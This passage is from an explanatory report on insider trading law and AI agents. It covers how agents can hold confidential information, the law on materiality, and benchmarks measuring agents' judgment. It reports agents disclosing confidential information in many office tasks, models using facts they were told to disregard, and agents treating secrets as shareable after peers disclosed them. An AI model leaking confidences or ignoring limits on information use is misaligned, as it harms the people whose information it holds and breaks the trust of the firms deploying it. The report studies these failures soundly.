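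App Annie had also told trading firms that it kept public companies' data out of the model. It had no written policy until April 2017, and that policy excluded only the revenue data of companies that earned more than 5 percent of their revenue from apps. App Annie paid $10 million and Schmitt paid $300,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2021) called the case its first enforcement action against an alternative data provider.

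The SEC charged App Annie with fraud for misleading its subscribers about how it made its estimates. It described the subscribers as "unknowing" and did not charge any of them in the order. Some had sent the company due diligence questionnaires and received false answers. An AI agent reading the feed would have seen a column of estimates and a license that allowed investment use, with no reason to object. An agent can verify that a license exists and what it permits, but a person has to decide whether to trust the vendor.

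### Possession or use

A firm that holds a forbidden fact may claim that it would have made the same trade without it. American courts have disagreed about that claim since the 1990s.

In *Teicher*, the trial judge told the jury that the government had to prove only that the defendants knowingly possessed the tips, not that the tips caused the trades. On appeal, the Second Circuit gave several reasons to favor this test. The SEC had long supported it, and the statute requires only deception "in connection with" a trade. The court also thought that material information "can not lay idle in the human brain" and that a tip changes decisions in ways nobody can trace, such as leading a trader to drop a plan to sell.

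The court also answered a version of the mosaic defense. Teicher and Frankel admitted that they collected tidbits of information to combine into a whole. The judges saw no reason to believe that such traders would treat the most valuable tidbit as irrelevant. But the court left the legal question open because any error in the jury instruction was harmless on these facts.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, disagreed in 1998. Its opinion in *United States v. Smith*, available on OpenJurist, concerned an insider at a company called PDA who sold his shares and shorted the stock when he knew that revenue would miss projections. The judges held that the government must prove that the insider actually used the information. They reasoned that an investor who decides on a trade, then learns a secret and trades as planned, has deceived nobody because the secret gave no advantage.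 Smith still lost, because the jury had been told that the information must be a "significant factor" in the trade, though not the only one, and he had told an acquaintance that he would short the stock because he knew it was about to fall.

Another appeals court had tried a compromise earlier that year, in *SEC v. Adler*. It presumed that an insider who held the information had used it, and let the insider prove otherwise. The Ninth Circuit could not adopt this in a criminal case, where the burden of proof must stay on the government.

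The SEC tried to end the dispute in 2000 with the awareness test in Rule 10b5-1 but did not fully succeed. Axelrod and Engelmyer, in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*, cite two appeals courts that went on requiring use without mentioning the rule. They also expect judges to give the SEC's reading less weight now that the Supreme Court has ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the dispute.

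### What an agent possesses

The Second Circuit's argument for the possession test depends on the premise that information can't go unused in a human brain. An AI agent's information can be stored in several places, and in some of them it can go unused.

The context is most like a brain, because any passage in it can affect every word the model writes next. If a leaked sales figure is in the context when an agent recommends a purchase, it is sensible to assume the agent used the figure.

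A retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents, and the model sees only what a search returns. A file that no search returned cannot have shaped the recommendation, and the search log can prove that it was not returned. The agent then had access to information without using it, which the court thought impossible for a human mind that held the information. Under a use test, the log would be a strong defense. Under an awareness test, the answer depends on whose awareness counts. Rule 10b5-1 protects a firm if the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the information and the firm had reasonable policies to prevent trading on inside information. When an agent makes the decision, there may be no such individual. A court would probably look to the manager who approved the trade and to the people who gave the agent access. It might give little weight to the fact that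 the agent did not open the deal folder if the agent was free to do so.

Shared memory consists of notes that agents write for later sessions or for one another. The notes are shorter than their sources and often omit where the information came from. They can also remain after the original document is deleted.

The most difficult case is a fact stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Such a fact has no file name or date, no log records its use, and the firm cannot simply delete it. Proskauer's *Five Considerations for Advisers Implementing AI in Investment Decisions* (2026) treats training data as a possible route for MNPI into trades, and suggests that advisers ask the provider about the data or get a contractual promise that it contains no MNPI.

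Wang measured how much a model can draw from its weights alone. He gave models only a stock's ticker and the relevant dates, and asked whether the share price would rise or fall relative to the market on an earnings announcement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was right 59.2 percent of the time for announcements before the end of its training data and 53.3 percent for later ones. When shown the company's name, an agent built on Google's Gemini earned 0.33 percent per announcement before its training cutoff and lost 0.26 percent afterward.

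All of this information was public by the time the models learned it, so nobody broke the law. But the gains came from knowledge that would not appear in a record of the agent's context. A firm can test for this by hiding the company's identity and checking whether the advice changes. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) applied this kind of masking to agents that trade Chinese shares and found that it changed both how they traded and how they scored.

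### From a deal file to a trading idea

Michael and colleagues warn of "cross-deal contamination", in which agents pool documents from several confidential matters. This could happen without anyone stealing anything, as an invented example shows.

An asset manager has one team that lends to private companies and another that trades shares. On Monday, a packaging maker applies for a loan and sends the lending team a presentation under a nondisclosure agreement that permits using it only to evaluate the loan. On one page, the packaging maker mentions that its largest customer, a listed food company called Corran, has told it in confidence that two of Corran's six plants will close in the spring. A lending analyst saves the file in a restricted folder.

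That night, indexing software cuts every new document at the firm into short passages. It converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and stores them all in one firm-wide index. The folder's access limits don't carry over to the passages.

On Wednesday, a share-trading analyst asks an agent about demand for food packaging. The agent's search returns the passages closest in meaning to the question, ten from the trade press and one from the presentation. The agent writes in a note that "supply chain sources expect Corran to close plants in the spring" and saves the note to shared memory. The following week the lending team declines the loan and deletes the presentation, as the agreement requires, but the note remains in shared memory.

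That Thursday, a second agent looks for shares likely to fall. It reads the note, adds Corran's published margins and a drop in Corran's job ads, and proposes a short sale. The portfolio manager sees a persuasive memo with nine public citations and one vague line, and approves the short sale.

The second agent could have followed the mosaic procedure correctly and still reached this result, because the text it saw looked like trade gossip. The firm had already lost the fact's provenance twice, in the index and in the note. A fraud case against the portfolio manager would be difficult because the manager didn't know about the presentation. The firm is more exposed, because broker-dealers and investment advisers must keep policies reasonably designed to prevent misuse of MNPI, and, as Michael and colleagues stress, the SEC can enforce that duty even if nobody trades.

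However, if the firm saved the second agent's inputs, it could run the agent 100 times with the note and 100 times without it, which is impossible with a human trader. If the agent proposed the short sale in 70 runs with the note and 15 without, the note clearly mattered, and the firm would have to accept that it had used the information. If the figures were 70 and 69, the firm would have good evidence that it had not. The test gives direct evidence about use of the information but almost none about awareness of it, and it can't remove information from the model's weights.

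### Using an AI analysis as the reason for a trade

Axelrod and Engelmyer describe a defense that AI may make more common. Someone receives an inside tip, asks an AI tool about the company, gets a detailed analysis in favor of buying, and buys. If charged, the trader presents the analysis as the real reason for the trade. They concede that a trader could have done much the same with Google searches ten years earlier, but think AI makes a coherent investment case far easier to obtain. They expect the defense to achieve little where knowingly possessing the tip is enough for liability, and to help where the government must prove the trader used it. They think it might create reasonable doubt in either case.

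Frankel tried something similar without AI. He bought American Brands options and then asked his colleague to research the company. After another member of the group was arrested, he rehearsed explanations with the colleague, including that they "did some research to justify the purchase of the options on fundamentals". A chatbot would have written better research, but it would also have recorded the time of his request, which a prosecutor could compare with the time of the tip.

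A favorable analysis is also easy to get. Suppose a tool supports buying in 40 percent of its answers, and a trader rephrases the question until one does. If the answers were independent, three attempts would produce at least one favorable analysis 78 percent of the time. The tip would still explain why the trader asked about that company rather than one of several thousand others. Even under the Ninth Circuit's test, a second reason for the trade doesn't help much if the tip remained a significant factor.

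The argument is much stronger when the analysis came before the tip. If an agent ranks 3,000 stocks every night and had put this one in its top ten a week before the tip, the trader has an independent reason to trade, as with the dated memo in the retailer example. The argument is weakest when the agent had the tip in its context, because then the analysis is not independent of the tip.

### Telling a model to disregard what it knows

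A firm might try to solve the problem by telling the agent to ignore the forbidden fact. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that tests a related ability, answering as if it were an earlier date. In one task, the researchers told the model to assume that the date was, for example, September 1, 2022, and to predict a large technology company's share price a year later. They first checked that the model could state the real price, then counted a "leak" if its forecast differed from that price by no more than 3 percent of the starting price.

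GPT-4o leaked later information in 86.6 percent of cases when told only to suppose the earlier date. Adding a sentence that forbade using later information cut this to 7.2 percent, but cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate only from 86.6 to 43.9 percent. The added sentence also increased the average gap between GPT-4o's forecasts and those of human analysts from 72 to 491. The model had apparently stopped using the answer without starting to reason like an analyst who never had it. No form of instruction brought any model's leakage below 38 percent when the task was to list notable research papers published before a given date.

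Those models date from 2024. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models from early 2026 on another of the benchmark's tasks, which asks for the exact date of an event that has supposedly not happened yet. Average leakage was 22 percent for GPT-5.4, 21 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 42 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 leaked in 50 percent of cases when the pretended date was one day before the event, and in 7 percent when it was thirty days before. The task is artificial, since the question reveals that the event occurs, and some leaks may be attempts to be helpful. Still, the wording of the instruction mattered more than it should. "Use only information available before [date]" worked better than "Assume today is [date]", and both worked better before the question than after it.

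Ding and colleagues then trained two small models on critiques that identified which facts in a proposed answer came too late and explained why. In the smaller model, leakage on the date questions fell from 77 percent to under 1 percent, while ordinary training on good answers reduced it only to 36 percent. On encyclopedia-style summaries, leakage fell only from 22 to 14 percent. The method is promising because it teaches a relation between a fact and a limit on its use, and a duty of confidence is also such a relation. But a date is a much simpler limit than a nondisclosure agreement, and the experiments did not show the model a forbidden document and ask it to proceed as if it had not read the document.

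### Keeping a confidence in the right setting

Other researchers test whether agents pass information to the wrong people. They usually start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of a patient, who may properly share medical data with a physician but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) breaks each flow of information into its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. Access to a fact does not justify every later use of it. Insider trading law works in much the same way, and the duty of confidence is one of the conditions for sharing.

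*AgentCIScope* (2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks involving email, calendars, documents and messages. Some of the information in the tasks was not appropriate to pass on. In a single run, the agents leaked such information in 32.5 to 94.4 percent of tasks, and agents that were good at finishing the work were not reliably good at keeping confidences. Repeating each task five times raised the rates by 4 to 19 percentage points, so a single test understates the risk from an agent that does the same job every day.

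Agents leaked credit card details 17 percent of the time and Social Security numbers 29 percent, but booking details 77 percent and personal preferences 85 percent. They seem to protect facts that look sensitive and miss those that are confidential only because of their context. Most MNPI is confidential for that second reason. A delivery schedule or a plant closure looks like ordinary business news, so a filter that searches for secret-looking text would probably let it through. These tests measure only disclosure, and an agent that never repeats a confidential fact may still trade on it.

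*Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents that saw their peers disclose sensitive facts became more likely to treat such facts as shareable. At the asset manager in the Corran example, one careless note in shared memory could therefore both spread a secret and lead other agents to treat deal information as normal material for research.

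## Deciding whether a fact is material

A nonpublic fact can go into a mosaic only if it is immaterial by itself. Whether it is immaterial depends on what investors already know, how likely the event behind the fact is, and how much the event would change the company. Courts have repeatedly refused to reduce this judgment to a number. In July 2026, a researcher tested AI agents on a similar judgment. The agents were better at recognizing that a fact was new than at judging how much it mattered.

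### The total mix of information

The test for materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a dispute over a shareholder vote. National Industries had bought 34 percent of TSC and nominated five of its ten directors. TSC's shareholders then voted on selling the company's assets to National. One of them complained that the proxy statement, the document the two companies sent before the vote, had left out important facts.

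An appeals court had called a fact material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because companies afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, which means the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The fact doesn't have to be important enough to change the shareholder's vote.

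The proxy statement had not mentioned that National's president was also chairman of TSC's board. But it had disclosed the 34 percent stake and the five directors, and had listed the president among them. Shareholders could already see that National had influence over TSC, so the Court would not declare the missing title material without a trial. The Court added that it would have done so if the companies had concealed the stake and the five directors. To judge whether a fact is material, an agent therefore also has to know what investors have already read.

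The proxy statement also omitted a bank's lower valuation of part of the payment for TSC's shares. The statement cited the bank's opinion that National was offering a "substantial premium" over the shares' market price, and at the prices printed in the statement, the premium on the common stock was 22 percent. The bank's lower valuation, which it had given privately, cut that premium to 2 percent on the appeals court's figures. The companies replied that TSC's shares had already risen on news of the deal, and that at earlier prices the premium was 14 percent even on the lower valuation. The Supreme Court left for trial the question of whether the omission was material. It said materiality requires "delicate assessments" of what a reasonable shareholder would infer, and told judges to decide it without a trial only if reasonable minds could not differ.

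### Events that may never happen

Many valuable secrets concern events that may not happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a merger discussed for two years. Combustion Engineering wanted to buy Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, and Basic publicly denied three times that anything was going on. In December 1978, Basic's board accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued.

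The Court adopted the total mix test for Rule 10b-5. For uncertain events, it added the Second Circuit's formula from the Texas Gulf Sulphur case, which balances an event's probability against its magnitude for the company. Evidence of probability includes board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and negotiations between the two companies' leaders. Magnitude depends on the size of the companies and the likely premium over the market price. The Court agreed with an earlier opinion by Judge Henry Friendly that being bought out is the most important event that can happen to a small company, because the company ceases to exist. News of such a merger can therefore become material while the deal is still unlikely.

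Suppose shares in a small valve maker are worth $20 if it stays independent and $30 if a larger company buys it. Investors see a 2 percent chance of a deal, so the shares trade at $20.20. An agent then learns one of the following facts.

| Nonpublic fact | Chance of a deal, before and after | Value per share, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two chief executives had lunch | 2% to 3% | $20.20 to $20.30 | 0.5% |
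| The valve maker's board has hired a bank to negotiate | 2% to 15% | $20.20 to $21.50 | 6.4% |
| The same, after newspapers have reported talks | 12% to 15% | $21.20 to $21.50 | 1.4% |
| The board has agreed on a price | 2% to 90% | $20.20 to $29.00 | 43.6% |

The hiring of the bank would very likely be material, although the deal still has an 85 percent chance of failing. If newspapers have already reported the talks, the hiring matters much less because the total mix has changed. Materiality also depends on which company's shares the firm wants to trade. If the buyer is so large that the deal would change its value by only 1 percent, the 13-point rise in probability is worth about 0.13 percent to its shareholders, so the same fact could be material to the valve maker's shares but immaterial to the buyer's.

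This arithmetic is useful because it makes an agent state its assumptions, which a reviewer can dispute. But the probabilities are guesses, and the Court did not say how large a change has to be to count as material.

### Why courts refuse a number

Before *Basic*, some appeals courts treated merger talks as immaterial until the companies agreed on the price and structure of the deal. That rule would be easy to program. Its supporters argued that news of tentative talks would mislead investors, but the Supreme Court, quoting another court, said this "assumes that investors are nitwits". They also argued that merger talks need secrecy. The Court replied that secrecy is relevant to when a company has to disclose information, not to whether the information is important.

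The supporters' last argument was that a clear rule is easier to follow. The Court agreed, but held that ease of use could not justify a test that would always treat too many or too few facts as material. The SEC later quoted this reasoning in Regulation FD. The Court also rejected a shortcut in the other direction, the lower court's holding that a company's denial of the talks made them material even if they would not have been otherwise.

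Drug companies later argued that a risk of side effects can never be material until it is known to be statistically significant, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *High Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Materiality Test*. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in a case against Matrixx, which sold a cold remedy called Zicam. Some users had reported losing their sense of smell. Investors can sue over undisclosed reports of side effects even if the number of reports is not statistically significant, according to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). The source, content and context of the reports all count. The context hurt Matrixx because its press release had suggested that studies had cleared Zicam, when the company had conducted none on the question. Companies still don't have to disclose every complaint, and statistical significance remains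 relevant, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality*.

Accountants had their own cutoff, treating an error in a company's accounts as immaterial if it was smaller than 5 percent. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which gives the staff's views and is not a binding rule, allows this figure as a first step but not as a substitute for the full analysis. A small error can be material if it hides a missed forecast, turns a loss into a profit, conceals a breach of a loan agreement or triggers a bonus for the managers. For example, if analysts expect earnings of $1.00 a share and a company reports $1.01 when the true figure is $0.99, the error is only about 2 percent, but it hides the fact that the company missed the forecast.

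Companies don't always treat errors above 5 percent of earnings as material either. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, studied letters between companies and the SEC. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers called an error immaterial although it exceeded 5 percent of earnings, often by a wide margin. Managers have reason to play down their own mistakes, so this is better evidence of how they argue than of what the law requires.

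These authorities rule out the simplest materiality check, a cutoff. In the Larkfield example, the card payment estimate was less than 2 standard errors from the company's guidance, but after *Matrixx* an agent can't treat the card data as immaterial for that reason alone. It has to consider who supplied the data, what they measure and what Larkfield has told investors. A cutoff can still help decide which facts the agent examines first.

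### A test of 14 agents

Harris (2026), in *Frontier Financial Judgement*, measured how well AI agents make a similar judgment. He asked professional hedge fund and equity analysts to invent 82 plausible events at real companies in the semiconductor supply chain, such as NVIDIA and ASML. For each event, an expert recorded whether the information was new, its importance to the company's valuation (none, low, medium or high), and the direction of its effect (positive, negative, neutral or unclear). In borderline cases, the experts could accept more than one answer for importance or direction.

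A language model turned each event into a realistic article, surrounded by the menus and advertisements of a web page. Harris bundled each article with five genuine recent articles and two older company documents. The bundles contained 656 items in all. The agents had to label every item and could search the web for background. Because the events were invented, the agents could not find the answer by searching or by checking how the share price moved afterwards.

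The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, matched the experts on all three labels in 52.4 percent of the 82 events. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 51.2 percent, one event fewer, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 39.0 percent. An agent that called every event old, unimportant and neutral would have scored up to 22 percent, because 18 of the events were old news. Two of the 14 agents did no better than that, even though nearly all their answers were usable. A third, Nemotron 3 Super, gave usable answers in only 28 cases and scored 8.5 percent.

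As a group, the agents judged importance least accurately. They were right about importance 49.0 percent of the time, about direction 54.0 percent and about newness 65.2 percent. Nemotron's failures lower all three figures, but without it the order is the same and accuracy on importance rises only to about 52 percent. Every agent did worse on importance than on newness, including GPT-5.5, which scored 62.2 percent on importance and 80.5 percent on newness.

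Models that made more web searches or cost more were not reliably more accurate. GPT-5.4 mini made 2,115 searches and got 54.1 percent of the individual labels right, while GPT-5.5 made 945 and got 71.1 percent right. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cost $3.15 for the whole test, slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.8, which cost $206.46, on complete answers.

Harris also estimated false positives by counting how often an agent marked one of the surrounding items as both new and of some importance. The rate ranged from 1.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 32.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nearly all of these errors involved recent articles. The agents flagged 20.9 percent of those, compared with 0.6 percent of the older documents, so they could recognize old filings but often mistook rewritten stories for new ones. No expert had labeled the surrounding items individually, so a few of the flagged articles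 may have been both new and of some importance.

Accuracy on the invented events was a poor guide to the false positive rate. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 differed by one label out of 246, yet GPT-5.4 flagged 5.7 percent of the surrounding items and Opus flagged 24.9 percent. A firm that chose between them on accuracy alone could give its reviewers about four times as many flagged items to read. But an agent can also keep its false positives low by rarely flagging anything. GPT-5.4 was right on 83.3 percent of the events that were old news and only 28.1 percent of those that were new.

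Harris ran every agent at a medium reasoning setting, and developers have released stronger models since July, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do. There were only 82 events, so small differences between agents mean little. The gap between scores on newness and importance is better supported, because it appeared in agents from several developers and at very different prices.

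### One changed word

All 14 agents got one event wrong. A company had told investors to expect a profit margin of "around 20%" in its main business, and a new article reported the outlook as "up to 20%". The expert labeled this as new information, highly important and negative. Eleven agents called it old news with no importance. They had found the earlier statement and concluded that the article repeated it, because the company, period, measure and number were the same. One of the others noticed the change and gave it an acceptable importance rating, but thought it was good news.

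The number is the same, but "around 20%" allows for 21 percent and "up to 20%" does not. If investors had expected 20 percent and now expect 19, their profit forecast falls by a twentieth. A lawyer comparing two drafts of a contract would notice the difference in wording. An agent that looks for matching facts can easily miss it, because nearly everything else in the two statements matches.

In another event, a company forecast that quarterly revenue would rise 10 percent from a year earlier. All 14 agents recognized the forecast as new and called it positive. But the company had earlier told investors to expect an improvement, and the figures implied a fall of at least 9 percent from the previous quarter. The agents accepted the headline's comparison with the year before instead of making the comparison with the previous quarter, which mattered to investors. They therefore misjudged the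 forecast's effect on the total mix of information, which determines materiality under the Supreme Court's test.

In a third event, a finance chief says that the operating margin of the company's largest division could reach about 80 percent. The division is so large that this figure implies results above the company's official forecast, and the expert rated it highly important. If the finance chief told an analyst this in private, it could look like the kind of immaterial detail that the mosaic theory allows analysts to use. An agent would have to multiply the margin by the division's revenue to see how much it reveals about the whole company's results.

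### Importance to investors and materiality in law

The importance that Harris's experts judged is close to legal materiality but not identical, because the experts used four grades and the law has only two categories, material and immaterial. An agent that answers "medium" when the expert chose "high" loses a point on the benchmark, although either answer would probably lead it to escalate in a compliance review. It loses the same point for calling a highly important fact unimportant, which is a much worse error. Agents might therefore be better at deciding whether a fact is material than their 49.0 percent on the benchmark suggests.

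The grades also combine two considerations that *Basic* treats separately: how likely an event is and how large it would be. The agents' instructions describe information of "low" importance as having a "limited or uncertain" connection to the company's value. An agent might reasonably label a 15 percent chance of a takeover low because it is uncertain, although a court could well find it material because a takeover is such a large event.

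The experts also differ from the reasonable investor in the legal standard. A hedge fund analyst who has followed a company for years will see at once what "up to 20%" means, while an ordinary investor may not. The mosaic theory allows skilled analysts to benefit from that difference. Experts could therefore label too many facts material. They could also miss some material facts. A valuation expert may give little weight to a small payment that conceals an unlawful transaction, although the SEC's staff would treat the concealment as a reason to find a minor error material.

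Harris accepts that other professionals could reasonably have chosen different labels, which raises the problem of how to score contested answers. The changed word is a poor example of this problem, because an agent that never notices the change has made no judgment about it.

### News about one company, shares in another

Some of the events in Harris's test concerned a competitor, and the agents had to work out what the news meant for the company they were covering. The SEC has similarly argued that confidential news about one company can be material to another company's shares. Matthew Panuwat worked in business development at Medivation, which made cancer drugs. On August 18, 2016, his chief executive emailed him that Pfizer would probably buy the company soon. Seven minutes later, Panuwat bought call options on the shares of Incyte, a different drug company. Call options gain value when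 the share price rises. Incyte's shares rose 7.7 percent when the acquisition became public, and he made about $107,000.

*Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (Wilson, MacKay and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case and criticizes the theory behind it, known as shadow trading. Panuwat owed Medivation a duty of confidence, much as O'Hagan owed one to his law firm. The new part of the case was the SEC's claim that the news about Medivation was material to Incyte because the two companies were "economically linked". They did no business with each other, and neither mentioned the other in its annual report. A jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024, and the judge imposed a penalty of $321,197, about three times his profit. The Ninth Circuit heard his appeal in June 2026 and had not ruled by August.

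The SEC's economic argument is plausible. Few medium-sized cancer drug companies were available to buy, so once Pfizer took one, other large drug makers might pay more for the rest. The test from *Basic* can be applied to one of these neighboring companies. Suppose its shares are worth $100 each if it stays independent and $150 in a takeover. If the news raises the chance of a takeover from 10 to 20 percent, the value of a share rises from $105 to $110, or nearly 5 percent. The Supreme Court also noted in *Basic* that trading by insiders can be a sign that information is material, and a purchase within seven minutes is a fairly clear sign. The wording of the SEC's own Rule 10b5-1 fits less well, because it refers to information about "that security or issuer", and the email was about Medivation.

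Wilson and colleagues object that the link between the companies has no clear boundary. The SEC described both as "mid-cap" (medium market value) cancer drug companies, but nobody in the case defined the term. A common definition is $2 billion to $10 billion, and Incyte was worth $14.3 billion the day before the announcement. This weakens the label more than the SEC's case. A reasonable investor would ask whether buyers saw the two companies as alternatives, and an investment bank's chart in the court record grouped them together.

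A more serious objection concerns fair notice, the constitutional principle that people must be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. An insider knows not to trade his own company's shares, but under the shadow trading theory he also has to work out which other companies are off-limits. The SEC can make that judgment after seeing which shares moved.

Wilson and colleagues tested whether a language model could identify the linked companies beforehand. They took 30 acquisitions announced between 2013 and 2023 in five industries. For each, they gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the section of the target's annual report in which managers discuss the business, and asked for ten similar companies. The model then read the same section of those companies' reports and scored their similarity to the target from 0 to 1, weighting products and technology at 40 percent, financial stage at 30 percent,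 and risks and markets at 30 percent. The researchers compared each company's score with its share return on the announcement day, after subtracting the return of a fund covering its industry.

They found almost no relationship. Across 217 observations, the correlation between a company's rank in similarity and its rank in returns was +0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the researchers randomly shuffled the returns among the companies in each deal, 37 percent of the shuffles gave a correlation at least that far from zero. The average correlation per deal was +0.05, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.08 to +0.18, so the data are consistent with a weak relationship but not with a moderate one.

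For Medivation, the model ranked Incyte third, and Incyte's shares beat the industry fund by 5.04 percent. But Puma Biotechnology, ranked ninth, beat the fund by 6.44 percent. The model may also have learned to associate Medivation with Incyte from news coverage of Panuwat's case.

The result gives the fair notice argument some support, since a capable model reading public filings could not predict which shares would gain most. That support is limited because the researchers scored each deal once, with one model, and did not compare the scores with a simpler method such as industry codes. They acknowledge that they therefore can't tell whether the filings lack the information, the model failed to extract it, or one-day returns are too noisy to predict.

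The correlation also treats gains and losses as opposites, although a large loss is as material as a large gain. When Amazon bought Whole Foods, the most similar grocers fell furthest, presumably because investors feared a stronger competitor. That is good evidence of an economic link, but it lowers the correlation. And the researchers compared only companies that the model had already selected as close peers, so the correlation does not test whether the model can tell which companies belong in that group. An insider needs to know whether a company is one of the ten closest competitors, rather than which of the ten will rise most.

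Panuwat was not in the model's position either. He worked in the industry, chose Incyte himself and did not need a ranking drawn from annual reports. His claim that he lacked notice is weaker than the same claim would be from an accountant at his company who happened to own shares in several drug makers. Some employers have since addressed part of the problem by forbidding shadow trading in their insider trading policies. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that about one in five public companies now does this, though an employee may still have to guess which companies the policy covers.

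The theory makes the materiality check much larger for an investment firm, because an agent that holds confidential news about one company has to consider every other company whose shares the firm might trade. The news could be trivial for the first company and important for another. The method that Wilson and colleagues tested seems unable to rank those companies precisely. A firm can instead suspend trading in the target's close competitors until the news is public. Suspending trading in the ten companies Gemini listed for Medivation would have stopped a purchase of Incyte, but it would also have kept the firm from trading the other nine for a few days.

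## How models apply legal standards to whole cases

An agent deciding whether to allow a trade must combine its findings about individual facts into one verdict, which can go wrong in two opposite ways. Rigid application means following the usual rule whatever the circumstances, as when an agent forbids a trade merely because one fact behind it was nonpublic. Ungrounded discretion means relying on reasons the law does not recognize, as when an agent allows a trade on a leaked figure because the company was going to publish it the next day. Researchers have recently begun to measure both failures, mostly outside securities law.

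### Criminal cases with two wrong answers

*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries, all with publicly released recordings or footage. For each case, a model receives the evidence, the background, the statutes that might apply and comparable precedents, but not the charge or the outcome. It then has to name the charge, decide how the case should end, set a sentence and give its reasons.

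Law professors and practicing lawyers wrote three judgments for every case. One gives the court's actual decision. The rigid judgment applies the matching statute to the facts and disregards the circumstances. The ungrounded judgment argues from the story of the case on grounds the law does not support. The researchers follow the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who described discretion as an open area inside a belt of restrictions. They needed two wrong answers because a judge can err by going beyond the restrictions or by failing to use the freedom they leave.

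The researchers then calculate which of the three judgments the model's outcome is closest to. The distance depends on whether the cases end in the same way and on how far apart the sentences are on a logarithmic scale, so the gap between one year and two counts about as much as the gap between ten and twenty. Suppose a court gives a first offender a suspended sentence of six months, the rigid judgment imposes two years in prison, and the ungrounded one lets the offender go. If a model answers 18 months in prison, its outcome is closest to the rigid judgment and is counted as a rigid error.

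A polarity score shows which way a model tends to miss. It is the number of rigid misses minus ungrounded misses, divided by the total number of misses. A score of +1 means every miss was rigid, and −1 means every miss was ungrounded. The researchers used 128 of the cases for the final test, and the numbers of misses below are calculated from their percentages.

| Model | Closest to the court | Rigid misses | Ungrounded misses | Polarity |
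|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.75% | 7 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.62% | 7 | 5 | +0.17 |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.84% | 10 | 3 | +0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.38% | 15 | 5 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.41% | 15 | 28 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.69% | 19 | 39 | −0.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.38% | 26 | 58 | −0.38 |

The four commercial models at the top erred toward the statute's default outcome (rigid misses). The three models at the bottom, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, erred toward unsupported grounds (ungrounded misses). The commercial models averaged about half as many rigid misses as the open-weight models (about 10 each, against 20) and less than a tenth as many ungrounded misses (3.5 against 42).

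The polarity scores of the best models are based on very few cases. GPT-5.6 missed eight, and if one of its seven rigid misses had gone the other way, its score would have been +0.50. A model with no lean would split eight misses at least as unevenly as seven to one about 7 percent of the time. Gemini's split of seven to five is no evidence of a lean. The four commercial models together have 39 rigid misses and 14 ungrounded ones, which is more convincing evidence, although they may have missed the same difficult cases. Polarity also doesn't measure how often a model is wrong, so a model that missed half the cases, equally in both directions, would score 0.

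The accuracy figures also call for caution. The labels depend only on outcomes, so a model whose sentence was closest to the ungrounded judgment may have argued from the statute throughout. GPT-5.6 gave exactly the court's sentence in 85 percent of cases, which is surprisingly often given how differently courts punish the same offense. The precedents may have helped, but the model may also have read about some of these public cases in training, although the researchers changed the participants' names. Models that cannot process sound received written descriptions of the recordings instead. When the researchers made the same change to JusticeAgent, a system they built around Qwen3.8-27B, its average accuracy fell by 24 points, so part of the gap between models may come from whether they can process sound rather than how well they judge.

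### Insider trading decisions from China

*Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on whole insider trading cases, though under Chinese law. Its benchmark, MSLR, contains 1,389 documents that China's securities regulator, top prosecutor's office and supreme court issued between 2005 and 2024. Legal experts designed a template that breaks the reasoning in each decision into the steps law students learn: identify the issue, state the rule, apply it to the facts and conclude. The team recorded about 43 items per decision.

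The researchers gave 19 models a description of each case and asked for a full analysis of who was liable. They measured recall, meaning how many of the recorded items each analysis matched. They also had one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, grade the logic of every analysis as A, B or C, and converted the grades to a score out of 100.

OpenAI's o1-mini had the best recall, at 72.5 percent, but scored only 69.7 for logic. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8 for logic with a recall of 65.8 percent, so an analysis can score well for logic and still leave out about a third of what the decision-makers considered. DeepSeek-R1 also graded the analyses and gave its own the highest marks, which raises the suspicion that it favored its own work. Legal experts graded 380 of the analyses and agreed with DeepSeek-R1 on 88 percent of them, but this sample included only 20 analyses from each model, which is too few to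 rule this out.

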